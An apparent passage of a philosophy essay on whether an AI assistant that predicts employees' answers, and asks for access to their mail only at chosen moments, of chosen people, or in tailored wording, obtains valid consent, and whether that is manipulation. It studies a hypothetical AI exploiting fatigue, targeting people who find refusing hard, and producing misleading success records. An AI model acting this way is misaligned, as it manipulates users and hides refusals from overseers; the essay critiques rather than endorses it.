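It matters whether people can inspect an attempt to influence them, and a tailored message is harder to inspect than a cafeteria counter. A customer who thinks the cafeteria is pushing cake can point at the counter, and other customers can look and agree or disagree. An employee who finds the assistant's message slanted can point only to that message. Colleagues may have received quite different ones, each reasonable when read alone, and only someone who compared them would see the slant. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a study in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. When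 the chatbot disclosed the ads, people trusted it less and found the ads more intrusive. So people dislike at least some tailoring once they know about it.

The two practices differ most in how they treat likely refusers. Someone who wants cake can take it however the manager arranges the counter. The employees who turned down Save More Tomorrow had all received the offer. DellaVigna and Linos could calculate an effect of 1.4 points only because they counted the people who ignored a letter. A selective solicitor's records leave out the people it expected to refuse, so nobody could use them to measure how much its wording changed people's answers.

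### Does it matter which wording the asker picks?

Every request needs some wording, just as the food in Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria has to be arranged in some way. A defender of the assistant could argue that choosing the wording people receive best is harmless and even considerate. But the cafeteria's manager could arrange the food to improve customers' health, to sell the most expensive dishes or by drawing lots, and the need for some arrangement isn't a reason to prefer any of these. An asker also doesn't have to vary the wording from person to person, or stay silent towards people whom no wording is likely to persuade.

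"Received best" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people understand the message and are glad of it later, or merely that more of them say yes. The same wording often achieves both, because a clear message about a useful service will appeal to people who want the service, but not when a clearer message would put people off. For example, 50 in 100 employees might agree to a message about better scheduling, with only 30 of the 50 realising that the assistant will read their private messages too. A plainer message might get only 40 yeses, but 36 of them from people who realise this.

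Choosing the wording separately for each person makes this problem worse. Suppose there are ten honest wordings, and an employee has a 5% chance of misreading each one in a way that makes the request sound more attractive. If the misreadings are independent, the employee has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of misreading at least one. A lawyer who checked the messages one at a time would find that each misleads only one reader in 20. But an assistant with accurate forecasts could find a misleading message for up to 400 of the 1,000 employees, and it would have reason to send that message to those who would refuse the other nine.

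This can happen even if the assistant doesn't intend to mislead, because its forecast doesn't distinguish an employee who understood the request from one who misread it. In practice, the true figure would be lower than 40%, since people who misread one version will often misread similar ones, but the effect is in the same direction whenever misunderstandings produce some of the yeses. The reply therefore works for an asker who chooses the wording people understand best, but not for one who considers only the predicted answer.

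### The screen before the official request

Some phone app developers select which users see an official request without forecasting anything. Before an iPhone app can track a user's activity across other companies' apps and websites, it must get permission through a system alert. Apple fixes the question and the two buttons, and the developer supplies a sentence explaining the purpose. An app can normally show this alert only once. A user who refuses has to go into the phone's settings to reverse the decision, so developers have a strong reason to avoid a refusal.

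The app can therefore show its own screen first, with a friendly explanation and buttons such as "Yes" and "Not now", and open the official alert only for users who tap "Yes". Appfigures' *How to Craft the Perfect ATT (App Tracking Transparency) Prompt*, a guide for developers, describes screens whose "don't allow" option stops the official alert from appearing, so that the app can show it later. The guide advises against these screens because Apple will eventually reject an app that uses them.

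In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users see the first screen, 400 tap "Yes" and 360 of those then allow tracking. The official record shows 400 requests and a success rate of 90%. If all 1,000 had gone straight to the alert and the same 360 had agreed, the rate would have been 36%. The phone has no record of the 600 users who said no on the first screen, so the app can ask them again next week. The first screen lowers the threshold for asking because a no there has almost no consequences for the app, which can pester people informally while its official requests look highly selective.

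This is more open than relying on a forecast, because every user learns what the app wants and gets to answer. But a user who taps "Not now" may reasonably believe the matter is settled.

Apple allows only one button on a screen that an app shows before the system's permission request. MacRumors' *Apple to Ban Apps That Reward Users for Enabling App Tracking* (2021) quotes an early version of the rule, under which the screen "must offer only one action, which must display the system alert". The July 2025 text of Apple's *Privacy*, part of its design guidelines, extends the rule to screens that precede requests for the camera, microphone, location, contacts and calendar. The button should have a label such as "Continue" or "Next", never "Allow", and the screen must not offer a way to close or cancel it. Apple's reason is that people can feel manipulated when a second button diverts them from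 making their choice.

Developers can find this heavy-handed. In *App Rejected*, a post on Apple's developer forum, one developer describes an app that explained why it needed the user's location and offered "Continue" and "Not Now". Apple's reviewers rejected it, writing that "the user should always proceed to the permission request after the message" and citing a clause in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* against manipulating, tricking or forcing people into consenting to unnecessary data access. The developer wanted to respect users' choices and avoid "unnecessary denial rates". Someone replied asking how the "Not Now" button benefits the user. A busy user benefits a little from being able to put off the decision, but the official alert also lets the user say no, and that answer binds the app.

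Developers did not follow Apple's guidelines closely, at least in 2024. *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission* (Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2024) examined the tracking requests of 4,000 iPhone apps. In 59% of them, the developer's sentence in the official alert misled users, offered an incentive, used confusing terms or failed to state the purpose clearly. For instance, some developers promised fewer ads, but allowing tracking does not reduce the number of ads.

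They also ran the apps automatically and found 273 with a screen before the alert. Apple gave developers more choice over the form of the request on these screens than in the alert, and developers used the screens more often to push for a yes. Only 22.7% of the screens described the purpose properly and avoided the other faults. About 35% offered an incentive but had no worse fault, compared with about 4% of the sentences in the official alerts. Among apps that had both a first screen and a sound sentence in the alert, 73.5% still used the screen to mislead or to offer an incentive.

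The study measured wording and incentives, so it doesn't show how many apps used a second button to filter out refusals. It may also have missed apps that withheld the official alert after a tap on "Not now", because its software tapped the screen at random for 30 seconds and counted a first screen only if it also reached that alert.

The one-button rule stops an app from asking users informally first and then withholding the official request from those who refuse. It does not require the app to show the first screen to everyone, or at any particular time. Apple advises developers to wait until a user tries a feature that needs the permission, but tracking for advertising rarely serves a feature the user has chosen. An app that predicts answers well could comply with the rule by showing its single "Continue" button only to users who are likely to agree, and the others would never reach the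 choice that Apple wants them to make.

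## Whether a consent obtained this way is valid

Whatever hour, employee and wording the assistant chooses, it reads a mailbox only after the owner has said yes. Here is a short argument that this is enough:

1. Each employee who says yes is competent, knows what the assistant proposes to do and is free to refuse.
2. Whether a yes is valid depends only on facts about the person who gives it and about the request they answered.
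3. Requests that the assistant did not make, to other people or at other times, change none of those facts.
4. Therefore each yes is valid.

People often ask for things when they expect a yes. Someone who needs a ladder asks a neighbour who is likely to lend one, on a day when that neighbour isn't using it, and nobody would call the ladder stolen. An objection to selective solicitation therefore has to explain what is wrong in the assistant's case without also condemning this kind of borrowing. The first premise is the most promising place to look, because even if it is true of most employees, it may be false of those the forecast leads the assistant to ask.

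### Freedom to refuse

In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty explains the effect of threats in terms of the complaints people can make against each other. Suppose a bully threatens to smash someone's glasses unless they agree to be pinched, and the victim agrees. If the victim later complains about the pinch, the bully can reply that the victim consented. But the victim can answer that the bully had no right to make smashed glasses the consequence of refusing, so the complaint about the pinch stands.

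Dougherty turns this exchange into the *Complaint Principle*. With one exception, which concerns threats from third parties, a person's consent is invalid if three things are true:

- The person consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on refusal.
- The person has a legitimate complaint against someone's attaching that penalty to a refusal.
- The complaint concerns the way the penalty alters the person's incentives for refusing.

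Consent can be invalid even when the asker means no harm. In one of Dougherty's cases, someone knows they will lose control and smash the glasses if refused, and warns the victim out of real concern. The consent is still invalid, because refusing would leave the victim just as badly off as if the asker had meant harm.

People can validly consent and still have a fair grievance about how their consent was obtained, and the last condition allows for this. In a variation on Dougherty's case of the struggling club owner, the owner's spouse publicly threatens to stay away unless let into the VIP area. The owner can rightly resent the threat because it is humiliating, but the grievance is about the humiliation, and the consent is valid.

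Ben would let the assistant read his mail only if it asked late on Thursday. He can refuse then, as on any other day, and get back to work without penalty. The Complaint Principle therefore does not invalidate his consent, or any other consent the assistant obtains by choosing when to ask, whom to ask or how to word the request.

That doesn't settle Ben's case, because Dougherty sets aside pressure that undermines a person's agency without changing their options, such as overwhelming them with emotion. Exhaustion at the end of a long week is more like being overwhelmed in this way than like being threatened.

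Employees may fear a penalty even if nobody has threatened them, and according to Dougherty that fear can be enough to invalidate their consent. The office example has so far assumed that nobody has this fear, but in a real company a few people would. Suppose that 40 employees say yes 98% of the time because of it, while 200 others like the idea and say yes 90% of the time. If the assistant asks all 240, it gets about 219 yeses, of which 39, or 18%, are invalid. If its developers raise the asking threshold to 0.95 to make it more cautious, it asks only the 40, and every yes it gets is invalid. Those consents would also have been invalid if the assistant had asked everyone, but the higher threshold excludes all the valid ones.

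### What the employee would say if told

Employees who say yes do not know about the forecast, but on Millum and Bromwich's account of consent, they don't need to. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the example of a volunteer who can validly consent to receive an experimental vaccine even though the trial is being run to find out how safe and effective it is. If consent can be valid despite that much ignorance about the act itself, it can presumably be valid when the employee doesn't know why the asker chose four o'clock.

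Still, some employees would care about the forecast. One way to identify them is a *disclosure test*, which checks whether an employee would agree even if the assistant added, "I am asking you now because I predicted that you would agree."

Telling people that the assistant asks only when it predicts a yes gives each of them very little information, because it is true of everyone the assistant asks. It would be more useful to tell each person how they would probably answer at other times. The assistant could tell Ana, whose assent is steady, "I expect you would agree at any time," and tell Ben, "I expect you would refuse at almost any other time this week."

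Ana reads her version, but the forecast gives her no reason to reconsider, because she has thought about mailbox access and knows why she wants it.

Ben might change his answer for either of two reasons. He might realise that he agreed only to get one more message off his screen. In that case he has learned something about his own decision from the disclosure, and his original yes looks less like a judgement about his mail. Or he might still think that better scheduling is worth it, but refuse because he dislikes an assistant that studies his moods. Then he understood what he was permitting, and his complaint, like the club owner's, is about how the asker treated him.

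Failing the test doesn't prove that a consent is invalid, because many facts would change people's answers if they knew them. A man who lends a friend his car might have refused if he had known that the friend was going to visit his former wife, but the friend hasn't stolen the car. If every such fact counted, hardly anyone would ever give valid consent. The forecast matters more if the assistant will use Ben's mail to improve its predictions about him, because then the forecasting is part of what he is being asked to permit. Permission to read mail for scheduling does not cover using it to improve those predictions.

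An assistant could predict who would agree even after full disclosure and ask only those people. Suppose 100 employees would agree to the ordinary request this afternoon, and 70 of them would also agree after reading why they are getting it. By asking only those 70, the assistant gives up access to 30 mailboxes it could have had, but none of the consents it gets depends on the employee not knowing the reason for the request.

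But an employee who is too tired to read the request won't read the disclosure either, and someone who agrees to everything will agree to this too. The test therefore works better against an asker that exploits ignorance than against one that exploits fatigue or a habit of agreeing. Passing it is least reassuring for the people whose consent is most doubtful.

If the assistant doesn't tell the 70 employees how it chose them because it predicts they wouldn't mind, it has their actual consent to having their mail read but only hypothetical consent to the way they were chosen. Enoch notes in *Flawed Consent* that it is controversial whether hypothetical consent can ever substitute for actual consent. The assistant has little reason to rely on hypothetical consent when it can tell people in one sentence.

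Wording raises the same questions. A surgeon can truthfully say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and patients are more likely to agree after hearing about survival. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (2024) argues that such effects do not generally invalidate consent. In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang argues that if ignorance can be a problem for consent to medical treatment, framing can be too, but that eliminating the effect of the framing solves the problem.

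Chwang's view is more convincing for patients whose answer would change with the wording. A patient who agrees on hearing the survival rate, but would refuse on hearing the death rate, has not clearly made up their mind about the risk. The surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, so this can't mean that such a patient can never consent. But the surgeon can give both figures, and a yes after that is much harder to doubt. The assistant could likewise show an employee the wording it expected them to reject as well as the wording it expected them to accept. An assistant that tailors its messages seeks out people who are easily swayed, while a surgeon who uses one phrase for everyone meets them only by chance.

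### One yes and nine predicted refusals

Ben would refuse if asked during nine of the ten half-days in a working week. Perhaps his yes on Thursday should not count, because it is so untypical.

Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, considers a related puzzle about why people can take their consent back. Alfred books an ear piercing, then loses his nerve on the day. The piercer knows that Alfred always does this and that he will later say the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to go ahead. Dougherty argues that, outside binding contracts, a person's present refusal takes priority over their earlier consent, as long as they are in a suitable state of mind when they refuse.

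Dougherty also considers a rule that would combine all of someone's past and present answers into an "overall consent". He rejects it because nobody knows how to combine them, and people who tried would make too many mistakes. His argument supports the validity of the consent the assistant gets from Ben. If Ben's actual past refusals would not override what he says now, refusals he never gave can hardly do so.

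However, one of Dougherty's reasons is weaker here than in ordinary life, because the assistant has already done a very similar sum by estimating how Ben would answer in every half-day. The better reason to count his yes as valid is that people need to be able to change their minds.

The two kinds of mistake are also not equally serious. If the piercer respects an untypical no, Alfred has to wait for his earring, whereas an assistant that acts on an untypical yes reads private mail. Dougherty defends the right to take consent back partly because people sometimes decide foolishly and want to be able to do so without giving others unwanted access. Anyone who accepts that reason should be uneasy about an assistant that waits to ask until the person is likely to decide foolishly.

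People disagree about how much a passing mood should count. Dougherty discusses Andy Egan's variation on the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the sirens. In Egan's version, the song leaves him calm and rational but temporarily changes what he wants, and he asks the sailors to untie him. Dougherty thinks they should, but when he asked the audience at a philosophy conference for a show of hands, they voted 27 to 10 that the sailors could keep Odysseus tied up. If most people would set aside a calm request because a song produced it, they might also set aside a calm yes that a backlog produced. But Ben's backlog is part of his job and may give him a good reason to want help, so there is less cause to treat his Thursday preference as not his own.

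A bigger problem arises on Friday, because the assistant keeps reading. Dougherty thinks the priority of present consent is a practical rule partly because people can usually find out what someone wants now by asking, which the assistant doesn't do because it expects a no.

Suppose Ben comes to regret his decision but never says so. Philosophers disagree about whether he has withdrawn his consent. As Renzo explains, some hold that consent is a state of mind, while others hold that a person must also communicate it. If a state of mind is enough, Ben's permission may have ended without a word, and the assistant's forecast is evidence that it has. If communication is necessary, the permission continues until he speaks up. Either way, his Thursday yes is a better basis for a single act that afternoon than for months of access.

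### Where the willingness came from

Someone can be free, well informed and consistent, and still say yes for a troubling reason. In Pettigrew's essay for the Blog of the APA, a host who offers a visitor an ornament may do so because the host always wants other people to get what those people want. If the host's family punished them as a child whenever they sought something for their own enjoyment, Pettigrew thinks it is wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, even if the offer is sincere. Taking it is perhaps less wrong than if the host had never offered it.

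Pettigrew accepts some preferences that grew out of injustice. Holt, another of his characters, never wanted children but has one because of unfair pressure from a partner and from society. Raising the child changes what Holt notices and values. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective. Pettigrew suggests that the difference is how free people were to make up their own minds. Holt could have paid close attention to the child and still reached a different view, whereas the host, under threat of punishment, had little choice about what to want.

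Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, proposes that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice played an appropriate role in causing it. Holt's case suggests that much depends on the word "appropriate", since an injustice somewhere in the history is not enough. On Enoch's view, as Pettigrew (2024) describes it in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, choices based on such preferences lose some of their usual protection against interference by others, so it would be serious to conclude from a score that an employee's preference is not autonomous.

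On Pettigrew's view, it is wrong for the visitor to take the ornament even though the visitor did not raise the host. By the same reasoning, the assistant is not excused just because it did nothing to form anyone's preferences. The visitor at least came across the ornament by chance. A selective solicitor is more like a visitor who has a file on every house in town and admires ornaments only where the owner learned as a child to give things away. The file may record only that these owners usually say yes, without mentioning their childhoods.

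The host's preference formed the same way whether the visitor came by chance or consulted the file, so the consent is probably no more defective in one case than in the other. But a visitor who consulted the file can't use ignorance as an excuse. A developer who builds a system to find people who rarely refuse should expect that others have taught some of them not to refuse, even without knowing which ones.

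All this is an objection to the first premise, because being competent, informed and free to refuse may not be enough for valid consent. It is consistent with the second premise, since a person's upbringing is a fact about that person.

Denying that such a consent is valid risks condescension. Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, discuss an affair between a 20-year-old student and a professor in his forties who has encouraged her infatuation. They believe that she consents and that the professor still seriously wrongs her. If everyone insists that the affair was wrong only because she could not consent, she has to choose between denying that he wronged her and accepting that she was not fully capable of making her own decision.

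An office request for mail matters much less, but employees who rarely refuse would face the same choice if the company declared their consent void. Many of them are easy-going and would be insulted. Unless fear or an unjust history explains why they said yes, it seems better to accept that they consented and ask whether the assistant should have sought them out.

### Who is asking

Under the second premise, facts about the request can matter, including who made it. Threats provide the clearest evidence that who makes a request can affect whether the consent is valid.

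Suppose a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and she asks the bystander to smash the teapot. The exception to Dougherty's Complaint Principle applies here. Dougherty thinks her consent is valid because she is sincerely authorising the bystander to act for her, in circumstances that the bystander cannot control. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) instead argue in *Consenting Under Coercion* that her consent is only partially valid, so it weakens but does not remove the bystander's duty to leave the teapot alone.

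The bystander therefore needs a further reason strong enough to outweigh what is left of the duty. Her request provides one because it lets her choose which loss to suffer. If she instead said that the bystander could smash the teapot or not and that she didn't care which, Bajaj and Tomlin think the bystander should leave it alone. Even when the bystander acts permissibly, some of the original wrong remains.

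Bajaj and Tomlin developed this account mainly for much graver cases, in which someone threatens to kill a person unless that person has sex with a third party. They argue that it is a mistake to call such consent fully valid merely because it can affect what the third party may do. If the person who makes the threat is also the one who receives the consent, it gives them no permission. The same pressure can therefore leave consent partially valid towards one person but invalid towards another.

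Could Ben's yes similarly be valid consent for a neutral asker but not for one that chose its moment? One assistant might pick a half-day at random and get Thursday afternoon, while another picks Thursday afternoon because of its forecast of his answer. Ben would receive the same message from each and give the same answer.

There is a case for treating the two assistants differently. Dougherty defends the bystander partly by arguing that the bystander could have done nothing to give the woman more control. The forecasting assistant could have given Ben more control. It did not cause his backlog, but it decided when to ask, knew that his answer would be different on Monday, and could have asked him to confirm it then. The random assistant could also have asked for confirmation, but it had no particular reason to think this was necessary.

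There is a stronger case that the forecast does not make Ben's consent any less valid. Bajaj and Tomlin's account concerns severe coercion, and nobody has coerced Ben. If his backlog weakens his consent, it does so equally for both assistants, since he is just as busy whichever one writes to him, and the forecast adds no further pressure. The forecasting assistant may have treated him worse, but his yes seems to permit as much as it would have if the other assistant had asked.

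Renzo takes a middle position, on which full consent requires the asker to be sensitive to what is in the other person's mind. Renzo imagines a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car, and silently waives his claim to it so that his son will not be a thief. Renzo calls this consent "defective" because the son doesn't know about it. It prevents one particular wrong but leaves a moral remainder, such as a duty to apologise, compensate or explain.

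The assistant is more attentive than the son because it waits for an answer. But it would act the same way on a yes from someone who had stopped reading, so it tracks what people say more closely than what they want. If that means it still owes Ben something, an explanation of why it asked when it did seems about right.

Power may affect whether consent is valid even where there is no coercion. Archard's *Exploited Consent* (1994) concerns professionals and the people who depend on them. According to Lewis, in *Can a Student “Consent” to a Sexual Relationship with a Professor?*, exploited consent is consent that a person gives to someone more powerful because of the difference in power. Archard's example is a pupil who sleeps with her teacher because he is her teacher, and would be very unlikely to do so otherwise.

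An employee's consent is exploited in Archard's sense if they would refuse an independent scheduling app but accept the company's assistant because it comes from their employer. If deference to the employer makes a yes more likely, an assistant that asks only when it predicts a yes will be more likely to ask these employees. By contrast, Ben's consent is not exploited in this sense if he agrees only because he is busy, since he would give the same answer to anyone who asked at that hour.

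Exploitation need not make consent invalid. Zwolinski (2018) argues in *Exploitation and Consent* that an exploitative exchange may involve no defect in consent. Ost makes a similar point about the law of England and Wales in *Breaching the Sexual Boundaries in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, discussing a cosmetic surgeon who offered a patient a free procedure in return for sexual favours. It is unclear whether the law treats such consent as invalid, and Ost thinks existing remedies miss the real wrong, which is the doctor's knowing breach of trust for personal gain.

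The office assistant breaches trust in a much milder way if it uses what employees told it for one purpose to get something else from them. It knows about Ben's backlog because he let it plan his work. If it uses that knowledge to predict when he will agree to give up more of his privacy, it misuses his trust, even if his consent is valid.

### What silence does to the people who would refuse

The best defence of the assistant is that it respects even the refusals it only predicts. An employee who would say no keeps their mail private, which is all a refusal would have achieved, and doesn't have to deal with the request. They have a right not to have the assistant read their mail without permission, but no obvious right to be asked. The assistant's behaviour is admirable compared with that of software that reads mail without permission and apologises afterwards, or keeps asking until people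 give in.

The defence holds for the mailboxes of employees who would never agree, but it is much weaker for Ben. If the assistant asked him in a randomly chosen half-day, he would probably refuse, and that refusal would be final because the assistant asks each person only once. A predicted refusal only delays the request by a few days, so the assistant can still ask him on Thursday, when he will agree.

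When the assistant doesn't ask, its mistakes also go uncorrected. Even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, three in ten of the people it gives a 0.3 chance of agreeing would have agreed. They can't correct the assistant because they don't know it has predicted their answer.

People who are asked for permission can also bargain. An employee who would refuse full access might agree if the assistant read only messages about meetings, or deleted its notes after a week. If the assistant asked everyone, some of these employees would probably say so. An assistant that asks only people who will accept the original terms never gets these counteroffers, so the most accommodating employees in effect set the terms for everyone.

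Employees who would have refused can have their own messages read because they don't know the request exists. In the office example, many of the people who write to employees are employees themselves. If half the staff let the assistant read their mail and are spread evenly through the company, a message to one colleague has a 50% chance of reaching a mailbox that the assistant reads. For a message to three colleagues, the chance that it reaches at least one such mailbox is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. An employee who knew about the arrangement could discuss sensitive matters in person, but one whom the assistant never asked might keep writing about them as before.

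Employees who don't know about a request can't oppose it together. If 500 people each receive a message they dislike, some will mention it at lunch, and they may ask the company to change the policy. A selective assistant writes to the people least likely to complain. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes how American law has come to rely more on consent while doubts about its moral effect have grown. It counts collective agreement among the values that consent is supposed to serve. Hundreds of private agreements from carefully chosen employees are not a collective agreement, and gathering them this way makes one harder to reach.

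These complaints are on behalf of the people who were not asked, or not asked on another day, and they don't show that Ana's yes is invalid. The third premise therefore holds for requests to other people, provided that the message doesn't falsely suggest that everyone is getting one. An employee who agrees because they believe the assistant asked the whole staff has a complaint about being misled.

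### Four kinds of case

A consent obtained this way may be invalid, so that reading the mail wrongs the person as if they had never agreed. It may be valid but wrongly obtained, so that the assistant is permitted to read the mail but the person has a fair grievance about how it got permission. Or it may be valid and properly obtained but part of a faulty pattern of asking, so that mainly other people have a grievance. A consent could also fall between valid and invalid, like the partly effective consents that Pettigrew describes.

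*Steady assent.* Ana's consent is valid, and the assistant did not wrong her by predicting it. Dougherty makes a similar point about threats. If a villain threatens to punish you for changing your mind after you have decided to let your sister stay in your spare room, your consent can still be valid because the threat didn't affect it. The prediction didn't affect Ana's answer either. Her yes can still contribute to a misleading success rate, but that is a fault in the pattern of asking. Steady assent is less reassuring when someone agrees out of fear, or because others punished them for wanting anything for themselves.

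*A chosen moment.* Ben's consent is invalid if he was too tired to understand what the assistant was proposing, whether the assistant chose the hour deliberately or at random. If he understood, his consent is valid, but the assistant may still have obtained it wrongly, depending on why he agreed on Thursday. If the backlog helped him see the point of better scheduling, he has little to complain about. If it merely wore him down, and the assistant had grounds to expect that he would refuse on any other day, he has a fair grievance. So does Carla if the assistant spends a month waiting for her single good day. Her consent that day is genuine, but it only weakly justifies reading her mail all year.

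When an assistant chooses whom to ask, it may favour people who find it hard to refuse. Most of their consents are valid, and it would be insulting to treat them otherwise. A few are invalid because the person feared a penalty for refusing, or less than fully effective because of how the person came to be so obliging. The assistant usually can't tell from its records which consents are which, so its developers have reason to find out before they let it favour people who score as likely to agree. If they know that it mainly picks people who struggle to say no and they leave it running, it obtains even the valid consents wrongly. If the scores reflect a real interest in the offer, the remaining fault is in the pattern of asking, because the people passed over never get to answer.

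*A chosen wording.* Selecting the wording is the kind of selection most likely to produce invalid consents, because wording can affect what people believe they are permitting. An employee who thinks the assistant will read only their calendar has not consented to it reading their mail, even if every sentence in the message was true. Tailoring the wording makes such misunderstandings more likely. If the employee understands the request but would have refused a different fair description of it, their consent is probably valid, though Chwang's view leaves room for doubt. The assistant could remove most of that doubt by showing the employee both descriptions. If it shows only one because it expects the other to get a no, the employee has good reason to object.

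## Whether the practice counts as manipulation

Even if Ben's consent on Thursday afternoon is valid, many people would call it manipulative to wait until he has a backlog before asking. This charge is about what the asker did, so it could apply to the forecasting assistant but not to one that picked the hour at random. Whether the charge is fair depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

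### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which people are not, and could not easily become, aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* they add that it exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Their leading example, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), is that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure", though this is disputed. A leaked document described how Facebook could detect such moods, but Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, notes that the company denied using the information to target advertisements.

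Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because they can work even when the target recognizes them. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* repeats a case in which a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may know exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another case, someone competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion openly offers them drinks until they give in at a stressful moment. Klenk also points out that the definition has an odd consequence for a car salesman who appeals to a customer's pride. If the customer sees through the appeal, the salesman no longer counts as manipulating them, though he has behaved in the same way.

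Robert Noggle's account treats manipulation as *trickery*. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks they should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and an irrational jealousy. The account has trouble with nagging, since a teenager can nag for a new phone without misleading anybody. Noggle has since widened the account, and *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses the wider version. On this version, manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, which can be a faulty state of mind or a choice against their better judgement, as when a parent buys the phone just to end the nagging.

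Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation is *pressure* that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Pressure can't account for all manipulation either, because someone can misdirect a person without pressuring them. Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

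Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is *indifferent* influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) applies this to YouTube's system for recommending the next video, which selects videos that serve its goal, whether or not they give the user a reason to watch. On this account, even good arguments can be manipulative. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who cares nothing about the environment but offers voters sound arguments for protecting it solely because the arguments win votes.

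A candidate who dresses smartly for a job interview is a harder case for Klenk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against the idea that all non-rational influence is manipulation. One good outfit tells an employer very little about what the candidate is like from day to day, yet it seems odd to call wearing it manipulative. Klenk's account also seems to count it as manipulative if the candidate chose the outfit only because it makes a good impression.

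### Wrongful influence without a manipulator

It may be hard to find anyone behind a trained assistant who intends to trick people. For social media, Graff considers whether the intention could lie with the company, its staff or the algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own. Perhaps none of the staff foresaw what the system would learn, and the claim that an algorithm has intentions is highly controversial. The same difficulty arises in the office, where a developer who penalised the assistant for refusals may only have wanted to make it less annoying.

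In Graff's example, Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. One evening a social network shows her photographs of her friends at parties, and she begins to feel that her life is dull. The network then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, because its algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements at such moments. Now suppose her friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert at the same moment. He doesn't know how she feels, so he doesn't manipulate her, even if her mood affects her answer just as much.

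Graff argues that the network wrongs Alice, whatever anyone intended, if it predictably puts her autonomy at risk and could have refrained. The wrong is a form of negligence, like that of a housing company whose building collapses on its tenants. On Graff's view, people are autonomous to the extent that they can act for good reasons that fit their own plans and commitments. An influencer can draw someone away from their plans by inducing a passing mood or exploiting an existing one. Losing one evening of French matters little, but if it keeps happening, Alice has less control over her life.

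Graff cites an argument by Mitchell and Douglas that persuading people with good reasons can still be wrongful, partly because it can harm autonomy, and that the risk is greater online. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, gives the related example of a politician called Peter, who uses only honest arguments based on evidence. Peter sends each voter the arguments most likely to persuade them, and sends nothing to people who will never support him, partly because they might start preparing objections.

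Mitchell complains that Peter misleads the voters he does write to. People normally assume that a speaker has included whatever is relevant, a norm of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice. Each voter therefore believes they have seen more or less all of Peter's case, when he has left out the parts they would dislike. Peter can't claim that he had to be brief, because he repeatedly shows each voter the same few arguments and could have used some of those messages for the arguments he left out.

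### Verdicts on the four ways of selecting

The table applies these views to four things a selective solicitor might do. The answers assume that the assistant's developers know how it chooses and leave it running, because otherwise the lack of an intention might decide several cases. In the first four rows, "yes" means the act is manipulation. In the last two rows, it means the act is wrongful to some degree, and Graff takes no position on whether to call such acts manipulation.

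| | Asking only people of steady assent | Choosing the moment | Choosing the person | Choosing the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if the moment is a weak one | Probably not | Yes, if an unnoticed effect of the wording decides the answer |
| Trickery | No | No, if the asker did not cause the mood | No | Yes, if the asker means to mislead |
| Pressure | No | No | Perhaps, for people who find it hard to refuse | Only if the message plays on guilt or fear |
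| Indifference | Yes, on a strict reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graff | No | Yes, if it happens often | Yes, if it often draws people away from their own plans | Yes, if it makes bad reasons look good |
| Mitchell | No | No | Only if recipients think everyone got the request | Yes, if it leaves out what would put the person off |

Suppose the assistant asks Ben when his backlog has left him in a low mood, and he agrees mainly to get the message off his screen. On Noggle's original account, the assistant has not tricked him, because it did not cause the mood. On the wider version, this may still be manipulation. If Ben says yes against his better judgement, the request worked through a mistake, and the assistant chose the time when he would make it. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, one of the earliest, also covers this case, because it includes "playing upon a supposed weakness" as well as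 deception.

The request counts as hidden influence because Ben doesn't know why it came at that moment and could not easily find out. If he guessed the reason and still gave in, the influence would no longer be hidden but would still be indifferent. The request doesn't pressure Ben, since he loses nothing by refusing. Mitchell's complaint does not apply, because Ben gets the same full message at any hour. Graff would say that the assistant exploited Ben's mood, though a single yes is a small harm to his autonomy.

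If the backlog instead reminds Ben how much he needs better scheduling, the assistant exploits no weakness and Ben agrees for a reason of his own. The request then no longer counts as manipulation on Graff's view or the hidden-influence account. It still counts as indifferent influence, because the assistant would have chosen the same hour whatever made him agree.

When the assistant chooses an employee because they find it hard to refuse, this is probably not hidden influence. The request is open, and the employee usually knows they find refusing hard. The assistant hides only its reason for choosing them, which doesn't affect their answer. It isn't trickery either, because the employee already tended to agree. It is less clear whether this is pressure. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver describe manipulation as deliberately putting pressure on the "manipulable features" of someone's motives.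 The assistant presses these employees no harder than anyone else, but it has looked for the people who feel the most pressure from an ordinary request.

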